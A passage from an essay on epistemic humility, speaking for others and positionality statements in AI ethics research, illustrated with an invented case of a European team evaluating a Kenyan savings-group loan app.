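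The survey cannot show whether working in AI changes people's values or whether people with certain values choose that work. Its results are also a reason to be cautious about inferring people's priorities from their identity, because the respondents most likely to put fairness first were political liberals, not people who reported having experienced discrimination.

Even when a company employs someone who notices a problem, her colleagues may not treat what she says as evidence. Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor*, interviewed 75 people who build, study or campaign about AI. One engineer's team was automating the answers in model cards, which are standard documents about a system's uses and limits, to make them objective. He was uneasy that two people might fill one in differently. Another interviewee, the only woman of colour on a virtual reality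 team, asked for a choice of skin colours because the device showed her hands as white. She first cited research on the business benefits of diversity, then her own experience of using the system. She was told that "nobody asked for it", and the hands became grey for everyone.

Widder concludes that AI ethics has gained respect by presenting itself as quantitative, and that this makes complaints from experience easier to dismiss. The virtual reality case fits that explanation, but the worker's managers had also ignored her published evidence, so they may simply have wanted to save money. Widder does not reject quantitative work, and praises a well-known study that measured how facial recognition performed by gender and skin type. The same preference for numbers could affect the loan guidance. If a borrower tells the European team that her whole group went without money because one member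 failed, she has described the fault exactly, but a fairness conference might still treat her account as an anecdote until someone quantified it.

### Marginalised and elite at once

In *Abstracted Away*, Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026), graduate students at Cornell and Stanford, describe being outsiders inside powerful institutions. All are women, two are Indian, one is mixed-race and Hispanic, one is queer and one is disabled. Over six months they recorded 16 hours of discussion about their experiences and looked for common themes.

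In one introductory course, an assignment required them to delete unusual patients from medical records before predicting insurance risk. They recognised people like themselves among the deletions. A discussion question raised the possible harm, but the automatic grader accepted only the "cleaned" data, and heavy deadlines made it easy to put the worry aside. Later, established researchers warned them against becoming just the "ethics person", whose technical skills colleagues would overlook.

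Collins would recognise the position of these students, who see what their discipline leaves out because they are partly outside it. But they also write that they "gain power from the very systems we seek to resist". Universities taught them the methods that alienated them, but they also found a reading group in Stanford's education school where they felt able to criticise their field. Their university affiliations probably help them get a hearing that the deleted patients would not.

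Their account is good evidence of how deadlines and career advice can suppress an objection. As they acknowledge, it cannot show how often this happens. They also left out details that might identify people, so readers cannot compare their account with the other side's. Being disabled or Indian at Stanford doesn't qualify them to speak for a disabled patient without insurance.

Institutions can also provide time to think. *From Vulnerable Data Subjects to Vulnerabilizing Data Practices* (Martinez Pandiani, Streefkerk and colleagues, 2026) describes a journalist's request to its lead author to use facial recognition and emotion detection to measure how often children appear in families' money-making YouTube videos, in support of stricter regulation. The team examined how the project might expose the children further, rather than just running the software, and planned to publish only totals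 without naming any channel. In their positionality statement, they credit ethics officers and review boards that "allow time for reflection and ethical deliberation". A freelance researcher with the same scruples but a tight deadline might have delivered the count. An ethics office doesn't guarantee reflection, though. According to the same paper, research ethics forms often reduce vulnerability to a box that applicants tick.

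### Competing interests and positions

A competing interest is a tie, usually financial, that gives someone a reason to prefer one result. Journals can define it by rule. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues' 2026 study, *Nature* asks authors to declare ties from the previous three years, *PNAS* from the previous four and *Science* from the previous five. An author must declare a grant that ended four and a half years ago to *Science* but not to the other two. The cut-off is arbitrary, but an author can apply it without understanding her own biases, and a stranger can check her answer against public records.

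No such rule works for a researcher's social position. Anyone could verify that a researcher grew up in Nairobi, but how that affects a definition of fairness depends on the question and requires interpretation. The remedies also differ. An editor with shares in the lender can sell them or let a colleague handle the paper, but nobody can give up an upbringing, and asking a Dalit researcher to withdraw from a study of caste would revive the Outsider doctrine that Merton rejected.

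A researcher's salary from Google is a competing interest in a paper about Google's products, and her job there also affects which data and colleagues she has access to. If she mentions the job only as part of her background, editors may miss a conflict they ought to manage. Readers who see only a competing-interest declaration learn who paid her but not what she could or couldn't examine.

Some pressures are hard to classify. Young and colleagues mention friendships with people in companies and worries about future employment, which a funding register would not record. Critics of industry also have ties to it. Two researchers on the 2026 social media study disclose that Google paid for their accommodation at a conference and that their research centre has received funding from Microsoft.

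If the lender pays for the savings-group guidance, the European team should declare the payment and any right the lender has to approve the draft. It should separately explain that it received individual scores without group membership, so it could not check whether the women got their loans.

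## Epistemic humility and speaking about others

Epistemic humility means that researchers recognise the limits of what they know and act on them in their claims and methods. If the European team tells readers that it never learned which borrowers belonged to which group, it admits one such limit. If it still claimed that the app treated women fairly, it would be failing to act on that limit.

### Owning a limitation

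The definition adapts a philosophical account of intellectual humility. Whitcomb, Battaly and colleagues (2015), in *Intellectual Humility*, begin with cases such as Mary, a well-read academic. When someone mentions an author as though everybody knew the name, Mary says that she has never heard of that person. Whitcomb and colleagues argue that humility consists in paying proper attention to one's intellectual limitations and owning them. These limitations include gaps in knowledge, mistakes, missing skills and bad habits such as jumping to conclusions. Someone who owns a limitation believes that she has it, cares about it and admits it when appropriate. She attributes bad results to it instead of blaming others, and feels regret rather than hostility when a colleague points it out.

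Allan Hazlett holds instead that humble people judge correctly how well supported their beliefs are. Whitcomb and colleagues object that a man could know his opinions on current affairs have no support and still make pronouncements about them. Another account equates humility with underestimating one's strengths, but a person can do that and still bristle at every criticism. On a view drawn from Robert Roberts and Jay Wood, humble people care unusually little about status. The counterexample is Professor P, a gifted philosopher who is too absorbed in his subject to think about status but explains away his mistakes. Conversely, a woman in a profession that sidelines people without status may have to care about hers, and she can still be humble.

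The man with the unsupported opinions is the most useful of these cases for judging research. A paper can describe its evidence accurately in its limitations paragraph and then make recommendations that don't take those limitations into account.

Whitcomb and colleagues count humility as an intellectual virtue only in people who want truth, knowledge or understanding. A greedy manager who cultivates humble habits to win promotion has the trait, but not as a virtue. The same would be true of a researcher who lists her limitations because referees like it. Her motive matters less to readers than to someone judging her character, because readers learn about the limitations either way.

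The account is less helpful about limitations that a researcher doesn't suspect. The European team didn't know it was missing the rule about the five members. Whitcomb and colleagues define humility by the limitations people have, not those they think they have, so being sincere wasn't enough to make the team humble. But they don't explain how the team could have discovered that it was missing the rule.

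### Habits that pass for humility

Low confidence can look like humility. If the team has counted 60 approvals among 100 men but writes that the app "may possibly" have approved 60, it is hedging something it knows. Whitcomb and colleagues place humility between arrogance, in which people overlook their limitations, and servility, in which they notice little else. A humble team would state the count without hedging and express uncertainty about questions such as whether a payment delayed by a funeral is a default.

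Politeness also differs from humility. An interviewer can thank a treasurer warmly, never interrupt her, and still write the paper he had planned before the trip. Baehr (2022), in *Limitations-Owning and the Interpersonal Dimensions of Intellectual Humility*, argues that some of the considerate behaviour people associate with humility expresses other virtues. He also thinks owning one's limitations has a strongly interpersonal side, so an interviewer who changes nothing has failed in his dealings with the treasurer as well as in his private reflection.

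A humble team would think that there may be a right answer about what is fair and that it is badly placed to find it. Relativism sounds modest too, but it differs from humility. Suppose the team declines to judge whether a group may read out the names of late payers, on the grounds that fairness is whatever each community says it is. The team could then be wrong only about what the community says.

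In *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, Alcoff (1991) illustrates the ritual disclaimer by imagining a middle-class white man who begins a talk with facts about himself, as an apology for any limits the talk may have. He leaves his listeners to work out how those facts bear on his argument. Alcoff thinks the disclaimer may even make things worse, because it can win him extra authority. Leaving such facts out is not necessarily arrogant, either. *The Problem of Speaking for Others Redux* defends a decision to omit a statement of the author's own relation to disability from a book on sex and disability, though nearly every academic text on disability includes one.

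Epistemic deference means handing a judgment to someone because of the group they belong to. Whitcomb and colleagues expect humble people to defer more often, but to people who don't share their limitation, when that limitation matters. If the team lets a Nairobi accountant decide what counts as a default because she is Kenyan, without asking whether she has ever belonged to a savings group, it has deferred without being humble.

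### Uma Narayan's two rules

In *Working Together Across Difference* (1988), the philosopher Uma Narayan proposed a way for outsiders to allow for gaps in their knowledge that they can't see. She argued that members of an oppressed group usually know more than sympathetic outsiders about how the oppression works from day to day, including its subtler forms and how it feels. She didn't claim that members always understand its causes or are never mistaken, and she thought outsiders could learn a great deal with effort.

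Her rule of methodological humility is that an outsider should assume she may be missing something, and that what looks like an insider's mistake might make sense if she knew more of the context. Her rule of methodological caution is that an outsider who still disagrees should criticise without dismissing, or appearing to dismiss, the insider's whole point of view.

Suppose a treasurer tells the European team that the app "gives the money to men", while the team's table shows 60 approvals for each sex. The team would probably record a misunderstanding unless it followed the rule of humility and asked what would have to be true for her to be right. That question leads quickly to the rule about the five members. Suppose she adds that the developers did it on purpose, but their records show that they had never heard of the five-member rule either. A cautious team can reject her explanation and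 keep her observation, which was correct and which nobody else had made.

Both rules have drawbacks. An outsider may always be missing something, so the rule of humility doesn't specify when she has asked enough. A workable limit would depend on how much harm a mistake would do and to whom. The team might accept one treasurer's word about which day the group meets, but not about whether women are losing loans. The rule of caution covers how criticism comes across as well as its content, so whether a critic has complied depends partly on the listener. A team afraid of giving offence could withhold a correction that the treasurer needed.

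Uma Narayan was also writing about people who work together politically and will see each other again. An interviewer goes home and writes alone, so she has to apply Narayan's rules to the transcript, when the person she interviewed is no longer there to object.

### Why speaking for others is risky, and silence is too

Alcoff asks what entitles academics to describe the needs and aims of people unlike themselves. She discusses Anne Cameron, a white Canadian novelist who wrote semi-fictional, first-person accounts of Native Canadian women's lives. At a feminist book fair in Montreal in 1988, Native writers asked Cameron to move aside because her books were making it harder for their own work to be taken seriously. They did not object to her intentions, and she agreed to their request.

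Alcoff doubts that speaking about people can be separated from speaking for them. Anyone who describes people's situation to an audience those people can't address is also representing their needs, intentionally or not. This applies to an AI researcher who claims only to speak about borrowers. Even permission doesn't remove the difficulty. When Alcoff asked her partner to speak for her in a hospital delivery room, he still had to interpret what she wanted.

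Her argument rests on two premises. The first is that who speaks, and to whom, always bears on the meaning and truth of what they say, so careful research is necessary but never sufficient to justify speaking for somebody. The second is that some positions are allied with oppression and others with resistance to it, so they are not equal politically, and therefore not equal as sources of knowledge.

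The weak point in Alcoff's argument is her claim that a speaker's position can affect whether a statement is true. Her best example is President George H. W. Bush, who in 1989 called Manuel Noriega a corrupt dictator standing in the way of democracy in Panama. Panama's opposition had been saying the same thing in almost the same words. When Bush, who went on to invade Panama, said it, he strengthened the belief that the United States was on the side of democracy in Latin America, which Alcoff considers false. But it was equally true that Noriega was corrupt, whether Bush or the opposition said so. The example shows that a speaker's position changes a statement's effects, and perhaps what listeners take it to mean. Alcoff anticipates this objection and replies that truth may not be separable from interpretation. Readers who think the two are separable can still accept most of her practical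 advice, because it depends on the effects of speaking.

Alcoff's case against silence is stronger. At a symposium, a prominent theorist invited to discuss the politics of postmodernism announced that as a white man he could not speak for feminist and postcolonial perspectives, and lectured on architecture instead. The audience, which included many white women and people from oppressed nationalities and races, did not get the discussion it had come for. Alcoff argues that no one can retreat to a neutral position. Saying nothing leaves the prevailing account unchallenged, and a speaker who says "I speak only for myself" avoids responsibility for her effects on others but still has those effects. Alcoff suspects that the wish to retreat is sometimes a wish to avoid criticism. Only people who already have a platform can give it up. If the European team abandoned its guidance out of modesty,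 the developers' definition of fairness would still determine who got loans.

Speaking for others can also do a great deal of good. Rigoberta Menchú, a Quiché woman from Guatemala, presented her life story as the story of all the country's poor, although its Indigenous communities have many languages and customs. Her book helped make the army's massacres known abroad. She had learned Spanish partly because landowners and the government paid interpreters to mistranslate what the Quiché said. She also describes well-meaning Europeans who came to help her village with new crops but misjudged what it needed. The villagers stayed friendly and ignored their advice.

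Alcoff would rather people spoke with one another than for one another. Where that isn't possible, she wants speakers to ask four things:

1. Why do I want to speak? The urge to teach rather than listen is often a desire for control, and a speaker should resist it for long enough to examine it.
2. How do my position and the setting affect what I am saying? Other people can help, because they notice aspects of a speaker's position that she misses.
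3. To whom am I accountable, and am I prepared to hear their criticism?
4. What will my words do once they reach an audience?

She considers the last question central but leaves open which effects count as good, which is awkward for researchers. Suppose the team discovers that some groups hide defaults from the lender to protect their members. An accurate report might lead the lender to stop serving those groups. That risk is a reason to think hard about whether and how to publish, but not a reason to doubt the finding. Researchers who confuse whether a finding should be published with whether it is true will start to doubt the findings they would prefer not to publish.

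A speaker cannot fully control the role that an audience gives her. Townsend and Lupin describe people whom others treat as a group's spokesperson even though neither they nor the group accept the role, sometimes despite repeated denials. A regulator in Nairobi who reads the team's guidance may take it as a statement of what savings groups want, whatever the team writes in the introduction. Stanford University's *Philosopher Wendy Salkin tackles the ethics of speaking for others* includes Salkin's example of the only Black person in a room, whom everyone else treats as speaking for all Black people. According to Stanford, Salkin thinks non-members may properly represent a marginalised group when a forum is designed to keep its members out, when members ask them to, or when doing so relieves members of the burden of always having to speak. None of these conditions would cover a team whose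 only reason for speaking was its interest in the subject.

### Two ways to wrong an interviewee

Miranda Fricker, the philosopher who popularized the term "epistemic injustice", uses it for wrongs that people suffer as knowers. Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than she deserves. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people cannot make sense of an important experience, or explain it to others, because their society lacks the concepts. Before the phrase "sexual harassment" existed, for instance, a woman who left a job because she was being harassed could struggle to explain why.

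Suppose that in an interview study, a female borrower and a male loan officer both say that a lending app punishes women for their neighbours' debts. If the analyst codes his remark as information about the system and hers as a complaint only because of who they are, that is testimonial injustice. It is not testimonial injustice if the analyst trusts the officer more because he has seen the records. To check whether the speakers' identities affected the coding, a colleague could code the transcripts again with names, sexes and jobs removed.

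Hermeneutical injustice is harder to catch because the transcript may contain nothing false. A woman whose whole group went without money might call it bad luck because she has no term for the mismatch between a score that treats her as an individual and a rule that treats her as part of a group. If the team's coding scheme has headings only for privacy, accuracy and bias, her account will end up under "other". Reading everything under "other" before settling the headings is an easy precaution.

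In *Moving Towards Epistemic Autonomy*, Ajmani, Bhatt and DeVito (2025) extend Fricker's ideas to research on how people use computers, drawing on six stories told by two trans women. They want researchers to start from a community's own vocabulary. They argue that when a paper replaces it with academic terms, participants learn that they are "worthy of being observed but not worthy of labeling" what they experience. Unlike in the harassment example, the participants already have the words, but the researchers don't use them. An outsider can therefore fix the problem without inventing a concept.

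Ajmani and colleagues also call for testimonial autonomy, which they define as the ability to govern one's own credibility. Their main example is a trans woman's right to state her gender without having to defend it. The principle is convincing there, and would also cover a borrower's account of how it felt when an app refused her. It would be much less convincing if it covered her explanation of why the app refused her, because she can't observe the reason. Ajmani and colleagues don't claim their approach suits every project.

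### Táíwò against deference

The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò accepts the basic claims of standpoint theory but objects to how people apply them. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, he describes how Helen, a freelance journalist, called to offer him her notes for a story she had abandoned because she didn't know what it was like to be Black. Táíwò is Black, but he is also a professor and had not grown up in the kind of poor neighbourhood she had in mind.

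Helen's offer went wrong, he argues, because of how people get into "the room", meaning any place where decisions or reputations are made. American immigration law favoured skilled workers such as his Nigerian parents, and their advantages helped him get into selective classes and then university. He contrasts roughly 112,000 Nigerian-Americans who have advanced degrees with 82 million Nigerians who live on less than a dollar a day. The same facts that made his life unlike those Helen wanted to write about led her to offer him the story. People who defer to whoever is in the room therefore tend to assist "elite capture", in which a group's most advantaged members control its agenda and resources.

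Deference also shifts responsibility onto the person deferred to. If the European team lets its one Kenyan colleague settle every question about the groups, she has to answer for mistakes on matters she may never have studied, while the Europeans can say that they listened. Táíwò calls this a cover for moral cowardice. Those who defer turn the other person into a caricature and lose the chance to engage with her as a colleague who might be wrong. Jacobin's *Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò* (2022), which introduces an interview with him, adds that deference weakens relationships between people with a common purpose.

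Instead, Táíwò wants people to build new rooms. After Flint, Michigan, changed its water supply in 2014, residents soon complained about the colour and smell of their tap water. The state's environmental agency, which had fifty trained scientists, insisted that the water was safe and left two contaminated samples out of a report on lead. Residents found scientists with laboratories, handed out sampling kits to neighbours and showed that the report was wrong. Táíwò writes that they needed the lead removed and didn't need anybody to understand how it felt to be poisoned. The emergency manager who had overseen the switch was African-American, like many of the people who drank the water.

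Táíwò grants that deference is often an improvement on what came before, that the person deferred to may well know more than anyone else present, and that people others have long ignored have good reason to value the respect. A defender of deference can further argue that an outsider who listens to insiders but keeps the final judgment for herself relies on the very judgment that is in doubt. If she can't tell when her background is misleading her, she may do better to follow a rule of accepting what insiders say than to weigh each case.

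Some invented figures illustrate this. Suppose the team has to predict whether a group will forgive each of 100 late payments, and gets 60 right. A long-standing member of the group gets 85 right, and their errors are independent. They will disagree about 43 payments on average, and the member will be right about 34 of those, or 79 per cent. Unless the team can tell which nine it got right, it should adopt her answer whenever they disagree. If the team instead consults a Nairobi accountant who gets 65 right, they will disagree about 47 payments on average, and the accountant will be right about 26 of those, or 55 per cent.

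Deferring can beat weighing each case, but nearly all of the benefit comes from choosing someone who knows about the matter, and the accountant is more likely to be in the room. The figures also apply only where there is a fact to predict, in this case what the group will do, so they give no reason to defer about whether the group ought to forgive the debt.

### When members disagree about the system

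Suppose the team interviews all 24 members of one group. Sixteen want to keep the app because it has ended quarrels over who gets the next loan. Eight want to get rid of it, and six of those share a phone with relatives and believe the app marks them down for their relatives' calls. A rule of deferring to the community can't settle this disagreement, because both sides belong to the community. If the team asks only the chair, it will hear one side and may mistake that side's view for the whole group's.

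Part of the disagreement is about whether people who share phones get lower scores, which the developers' records can show. If they do, the six are right, however many neighbours think otherwise. The members may then still disagree about whether ending the quarrels is worth the lower scores.

The team can be humble and still assert quite a lot. It can report that 16 of the 24 want to keep the app and that the objections come mostly from people who share phones. It can state flatly what the records show. It can also give its own opinion, for instance that the app should stop using call records because using them disadvantages people who can't afford a second phone, as long as it gives the reason and presents the view as its own. Leaving the opinion out would not make the paper neutral, because the team's choice of which complaint to describe first would probably reveal it.

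The team cannot say that "the community supports the app", or that Kenyan savings groups do. It also cannot present the eight as the group's authentic voice just because they are poorer, though it may argue that their complaint is more serious. Uma Narayan's rule of caution applies whichever side the team takes. If it sides with the eight, it still has to explain what the quarrels were like, or readers will think the other sixteen are fools.

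### When a local norm harms a minority

Outsiders find it harder to know what to say when most of a community accepts a norm that harms a few of its members. *Epistemological Privilege and Collaborative Research* (2013) gives a real example that doesn't involve AI. An American researcher listened to Veronica, a woman almost exactly her age who had left home to be married at twelve. Veronica blamed her brothers for taking money for her, and her church for forging her birth certificate. She had forgiven her husband and the people who stigmatised her, but felt her life was ruined.

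An outsider who refused to criticise local custom would have been deferring to the brothers and the church, although Veronica is as much an insider as they are. The researcher needed no theory of her own to see that somebody had been harmed. Humility is a reason here to repeat Veronica's criticism, and also to avoid inferring from one life how common such marriages are or how the rest of the village regards them.

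In a version with the loan app, the groups in one district have always put fishing families last in the queue for loans. The developers trained the app on the groups' past decisions. Among applicants who had repaid every earlier loan, it approves 45 of 50 from farming families and 20 of 50 from fishing families. When the team asks about this, the groups' officers, all farmers, say it is the custom.

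The team can publish the two figures, but before calling the difference unjust, it should ask what it might be missing. Perhaps fishing families borrow at a different season, or pay less into the pot in return for waiting. The team should ask the fishing families themselves, out of the officers' hearing. If no such explanation holds up, the team may say that the custom is unfair and that the app should not reproduce it. Being foreign is a reason to check that judgment more carefully, but if the team said nothing, the farmers' view would stay built into the software.

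How much checking the team needs depends on the kind of harm. Losing a loan or being married at twelve is bad for a person by almost any account. Whether having one's name read out last is an insult depends on what the order means locally, and an outsider who is sure without asking is probably guessing.

Suppose the fishing families say they don't mind. They may mean it, or they may have learned not to expect anything better. The team can report the answer alongside the figures and say why it still objects. It cannot claim that the families would object if they were free to, because it has no evidence of that.

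They might instead agree with all of the criticism but ask the team not to publish it, because the farmers would know who had talked. The team would then know enough to say that the custom is unfair. But the decision to publish raises Alcoff's question about effects, and the people who would suffer those effects have already answered it. The team could still privately tell the developers to stop training the app on past decisions, if it could do so without revealing who had complained.

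## What positionality statements say in AI ethics papers

Researchers who notice a limit to what they can know have to tell readers about it. Much of this belongs in a paper's methods or limitations section, but AI ethics papers now often use a positionality statement for what concerns the researchers themselves. How much readers learn from the statement depends on whether it only discloses an attribute of the author or engages with that attribute by explaining how it affected the research.

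### How the statements reached AI conferences

Olteanu, Ekstrand and colleagues (2023), in *Responsible AI Research Needs Impact Statements Too*, argued that people who study the harms of AI should examine their own work as critically as they examine everyone else's. The big machine-learning conferences had begun asking authors to discuss the possible ill effects of their research. The idea came partly from the responsible AI community, yet that community's own conferences did not enforce any such rule. Olteanu and colleagues asked for four separate passages, which authors had tended to run together:

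- A positionality statement covers how the authors' training, experience and goals might affect their approach. The European team might write that it learned about credit from banks that lend to individuals.
- An ethical considerations statement covers worries that arose during the work, such as whether borrowers felt free to refuse an interview.
- A discussion of limitations covers data and methods, for instance the lack of records showing who belonged to which borrowing group.
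- An adverse impact statement covers what could go wrong after publication. The lender might quote the guidance in its advertising.

Authors do not have to reveal their race, sex or any other sensitive attribute. Those who believe their outlook has no effect on their work can say so, though readers could not check this. Olteanu and colleagues end with a statement of their own, which they call imperfect. It mainly lists the four authors' research interests. One author mentions five years of involvement with FAccT, which is useful to know because the paper proposes rules for FAccT. The statement does not mention that two of the four work for Microsoft.

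In 2024 FAccT's programme chairs recommended that authors include positionality statements, and many more did. The guide for the 2027 conference is milder and makes the statement optional, although it requires authors to declare whether they used generative AI (ACM FAccT, 2026). It describes the statement as a short summary of how the authors' background and experiences "inform or shape the work", so a bare list of attributes would not fit. The statement goes in a section at the end that doesn't count towards the page limit. Authors are supposed to discuss the limitations of their methods in the main text, not in this statement.

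Because review is anonymous, reviewers usually don't see the positionality statement. ACM FAccT tells authors in one passage of the guide to leave the statement out of the anonymous version if it might identify them, and in another to leave it out, without that condition. The conference may reject a paper unread for breaking the anonymity rules, so cautious authors will leave the statement out. It is therefore usually one of the few parts of the published paper that no referee has questioned. A referee can still ask the European team why it counted applicants instead of groups, since the count is in the main text, but she has to think of the question without knowing that nobody on the team has lived in Kenya.

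### What the reviews found

Positionality statements used to be rare even in research about identity. De Sousa, de Souza Santos and Gama (2024), in *Integrating Positionality Statements in Empirical Software Engineering Research*, searched 131 studies of diversity in software engineering, none later than May 2020. None contained the words "positionality" or "reflexivity". One had a section headed "Position Statement", and four others touched on the authors' position indirectly. The search may have missed a few, because the team did not closely read the 44 papers that contained none of the search terms. In research on privacy and marginalised groups, *Privacy Research with Marginalized Groups* (2022) found statements in a minority of papers, which de Sousa and colleagues put at 23 per cent of 88.

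De Sousa and colleagues also wrote to 285 diversity-study authors in 2024, and 21 answered. Most of the respondents' comments on positionality were sensible. They described it as a way to reflect on how their lives might affect a study, and several said they relied on having a mixed team. One complained that anonymous review makes it difficult to include a statement. People who already knew the term were probably more likely to reply, so the survey doesn't show that software engineers in general understand it.

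Schroeder, Pareek and Barocas (2025), in *Disclosure without Engagement*, analysed every positionality statement in FAccT papers from 2018 to 2024. Some were thoughtful, but others disclosed parts of the authors' identities without discussing what effect these might have had. Singh, Dechant and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Positionality in HCI*, similarly found that authors in eleven years of CHI papers seldom discussed how their position influenced the research. They also surveyed 75 HCI researchers and report that people often regard the statements as a box-ticking exercise.

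Neither review can establish how much the authors reflected while they were working. Readers have only the statement, and Schroeder and colleagues worry that they may fill its gaps with stereotypes. If an author writes only that she is Kenyan, for example, readers may assume she knows how savings groups work.

Schroeder and colleagues also found a notable lack of reflection on industry ties. Some authors may think they have dealt with those ties elsewhere, since FAccT has a separate section for funding and outside interests.

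A third problem they describe is the use of identity to excuse a choice of method. Suppose the European team writes that, as Europeans, its members did not feel entitled to interview borrowers. This modest-sounding explanation leaves out that the team could have worked with a Kenyan interviewer or spent longer in the villages. It decided not to, perhaps for good reasons such as cost, and readers need those reasons to judge the decision.

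According to Singh and colleagues, authors mostly confine positionality statements to sensitive research topics. This restriction is odd because position can also affect work that nobody considers sensitive, such as the European team's table of applicants. *Privacy Research with Marginalized Groups* makes the related point that political beliefs and disciplinary training can be more informative than identity.

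### Four questions to ask of a statement

A reader can tell whether a statement goes beyond disclosure by looking for the answers to four questions:

1. Which attribute of the authors is supposed to matter?
2. Which research decision did it affect?
3. In which direction did it probably push the result?
4. What check did the authors make, or what check could a reader make?

Authors most easily skip the question about direction. "Our backgrounds may have influenced our analysis" is true of every paper, so it gives readers no reason to treat this one differently. By contrast, "Our backgrounds probably led us to overestimate how many women got loans" could be false, and a reader who believes it knows which figure to distrust. When authors don't know the direction, it is better to admit that than to guess, and their answers to the other three questions are still useful.

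Three papers contain quite different positionality statements. *RAI Guidelines* (Constantinides, Bogucka and colleagues, 2024) presents 22 guidelines for people who build AI systems. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2023) studies 27 toolkits meant to help developers act ethically. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviews 59 computing papers that use imagined futures to explore what a technology might do.

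| | Constantinides and colleagues | Wong and colleagues | Barnett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | Sex, region of origin, expertise, Western employer | Living in the United States; earlier research with technology workers | Three white authors and one Asian author |
| Decision | Every stage of the research | Searching in English; choosing to study toolkits; looking for gaps between rhetoric and practice | How to report on marginalised groups |
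| Direction | Not stated | Partly stated: the focus on toolkits may hide other ways of acting | Implied: the authors' own verdicts might misrepresent these groups |
| Check | None | None in the statement | Readers can compare the descriptions and quotations with the original papers |

Constantinides and colleagues disclose a good deal, but then write that their position may have influenced their questions, methods, design and analysis, which covers the whole study. They could have named specific decisions, such as starting from 17 papers picked without a systematic search, comparing their guidelines with the European Union's AI Act and international standards, and testing them with 14 people from a large technology company. They might have helped readers more by warning that an industrial laboratory in Europe is likely to write guidelines that suit big firms under European law, and that they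 had not tested theirs with a small firm outside Europe.

Three of the five authors had also written *WEIRD FAccTs*, published the year before, which showed how heavily fairness research relies on data about Westerners. Their positionality statement is vague, but that doesn't mean they hadn't thought about their position.

Wong and colleagues do much better. They connect their location and their English searches to the set of toolkits they found. They explain that their earlier research led them to think in terms of toolkits, and that their research questions came partly from already knowing of gaps between what companies say and do about ethics. Readers learn that the researchers were looking for shortcomings and can take that into account when the paper reports some.

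Their methods section also shows how hard it is to measure the effect of language. They started with 57 candidates and dropped one because it wasn't in English. All five of their Google search phrases were in English and would rarely have turned up anything in another language, so the single exclusion doesn't show that language hardly mattered. Somebody could repeat the searches in Spanish or Hindi to see what appears.

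Even this statement discloses some facts without engaging with them. All three authors write that they are male but draw no conclusion from it. One of them has contributed to several fairness resources and worked on fairness at large technology companies. The statement doesn't include whether any of those resources was among the 27 toolkits, which would have been more useful to know than his sex.

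Barnett and colleagues go further and change their paper because of their position. Twelve of the papers they reviewed tried to help marginalised groups imagine the future of technology. The team reported how the groups used the method without recommending how they should use it, and quoted directly where it could. Readers can verify this, but most of the quotations come from the researchers who wrote those papers rather than from the communities. Four of the twelve papers are about people with disabilities or chronic illnesses, but the statement explains the team's caution only in terms of race.

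It is also unclear whether the caution was right. A white reviewer can notice that a workshop had too few participants to support its conclusions, and those participants might be glad if she pointed it out. If Barnett and colleagues held back criticisms like that, their statement excuses a choice of method in the way Schroeder and colleagues object to. It doesn't if they only refrained from telling Black communities how to imagine their own future.

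The best short example may be an older one that never uses the word "positionality". De Sousa and colleagues quote a paper about Black women in computing by a team of Black men and women who wanted to disrupt the field's norms. The team saw a risk of rejecting experiences unlike their own, so they included all the variation in the women's interviews. In two or three sentences, they name an attribute, a decision and the likely direction of error, and describe a precaution whose results readers can look for in the findings. The one paper with a "Position Statement" heading, which shares an author with the paper on Black women in computing, describes the team's identity and more than 18 years of research but, as De Sousa and colleagues note, doesn't discuss the biases such closeness might bring.

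In another of the older papers, two women and two men studied how people perceive the performance of each sex. They wrote that having several researchers evaluate the data reduced the risk of bias. That precaution may well have helped, but four people can share an assumption. Readers would have learned more from a count of how often the women and the men interpreted an answer differently.

### Two statements for the savings groups

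A weak statement by the European team might read:

> We are five researchers, three women and two men, at a European university. Our backgrounds are in computer science, law and philosophy, and none of us is Kenyan. We acknowledge that our identities and experiences may have affected our work at every stage.

A strong one might read:

> None of us has lived in Kenya, and those of us who study credit learned about it from banks that lend to individuals, so we began by counting how many applicants the app approved. This made the app look fairer to women than it is, because a women's group gets its loan only if all five members pass. We learned of this rule from a treasurer's complaint. When we recounted by group, we found that only 10 of the 60 women the app had approved had received money. We speak some Swahili but no Luo, so in four of the 20 groups the treasurer interpreted for us, and members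 who owed the group money may have said less in front of her. A Luo speaker from outside the groups later repeated three of these 12 interviews and heard two complaints that we had missed. We have not repeated the other nine, so we have probably underestimated how many members object to the app.

Both statements say that the authors are outsiders. The strong one adds their training in bank lending, because it led them to count individuals. It leaves out their sex, which had no effect that they know of. If women had spoken more freely to the female interviewers, the statement should have included the authors' sex.

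The weak statement mentions "every stage", while the strong one names two decisions, the unit of counting and the choice of interpreter. Because these examples show what kind of decision the team has already considered, a reader who has worked with savings groups might more easily think of a third, such as interviewing on market day, when the poorest members are away.

Both errors in the strong statement made the app look better than it was. This pattern is more useful to a reader than either error alone, because it suggests that any mistakes still in the guidance may also favor the app. A regulator could reasonably accept the team's criticisms of the app but ask for more evidence before accepting the team's praise.

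The recount fully corrected the first error because the developers had records for every group. The repeated interviews showed only that a problem existed, and the team reports how many interviews it did not repeat. Without that number, readers might assume that the Luo speaker had dealt with the whole problem.

The strong statement is more than three times as long as the weak one, and FAccT would probably object to it, because much of it concerns limitations of method. The team could describe the recount and the interpreters in the methods section instead, where reviewers could read about them without anything identifying the authors. The final statement could then explain in two sentences why the team started with individuals and why it needed interpreters.

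The strong statement benefited from a treasurer's complaint, which careful writing could not have replaced. If she had kept quiet, the team could honestly have written the weak version and believed it was thorough. Authors can report only the influences they have discovered, so the quality of a statement depends mostly on what they did months before writing it.

### Reflexivity while there is still time to change the study

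ACM FAccT refers authors to British material on AI ethics and governance for guidance on how to reflect on their positionality. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, has developed such guidance for people running AI projects. It places the reflection much earlier than the final version of a paper, when a team can still revise the text but not change its sample. *Stakeholder Engagement Process* treats positionality reflection as the inward-facing half of a team's work and community involvement as the outward-facing half. In *Reflect on Purpose, Positionality and Power*, the institute asks teams to examine how the limits of their perspective and imbalances of power might affect a project's fairness and aims.

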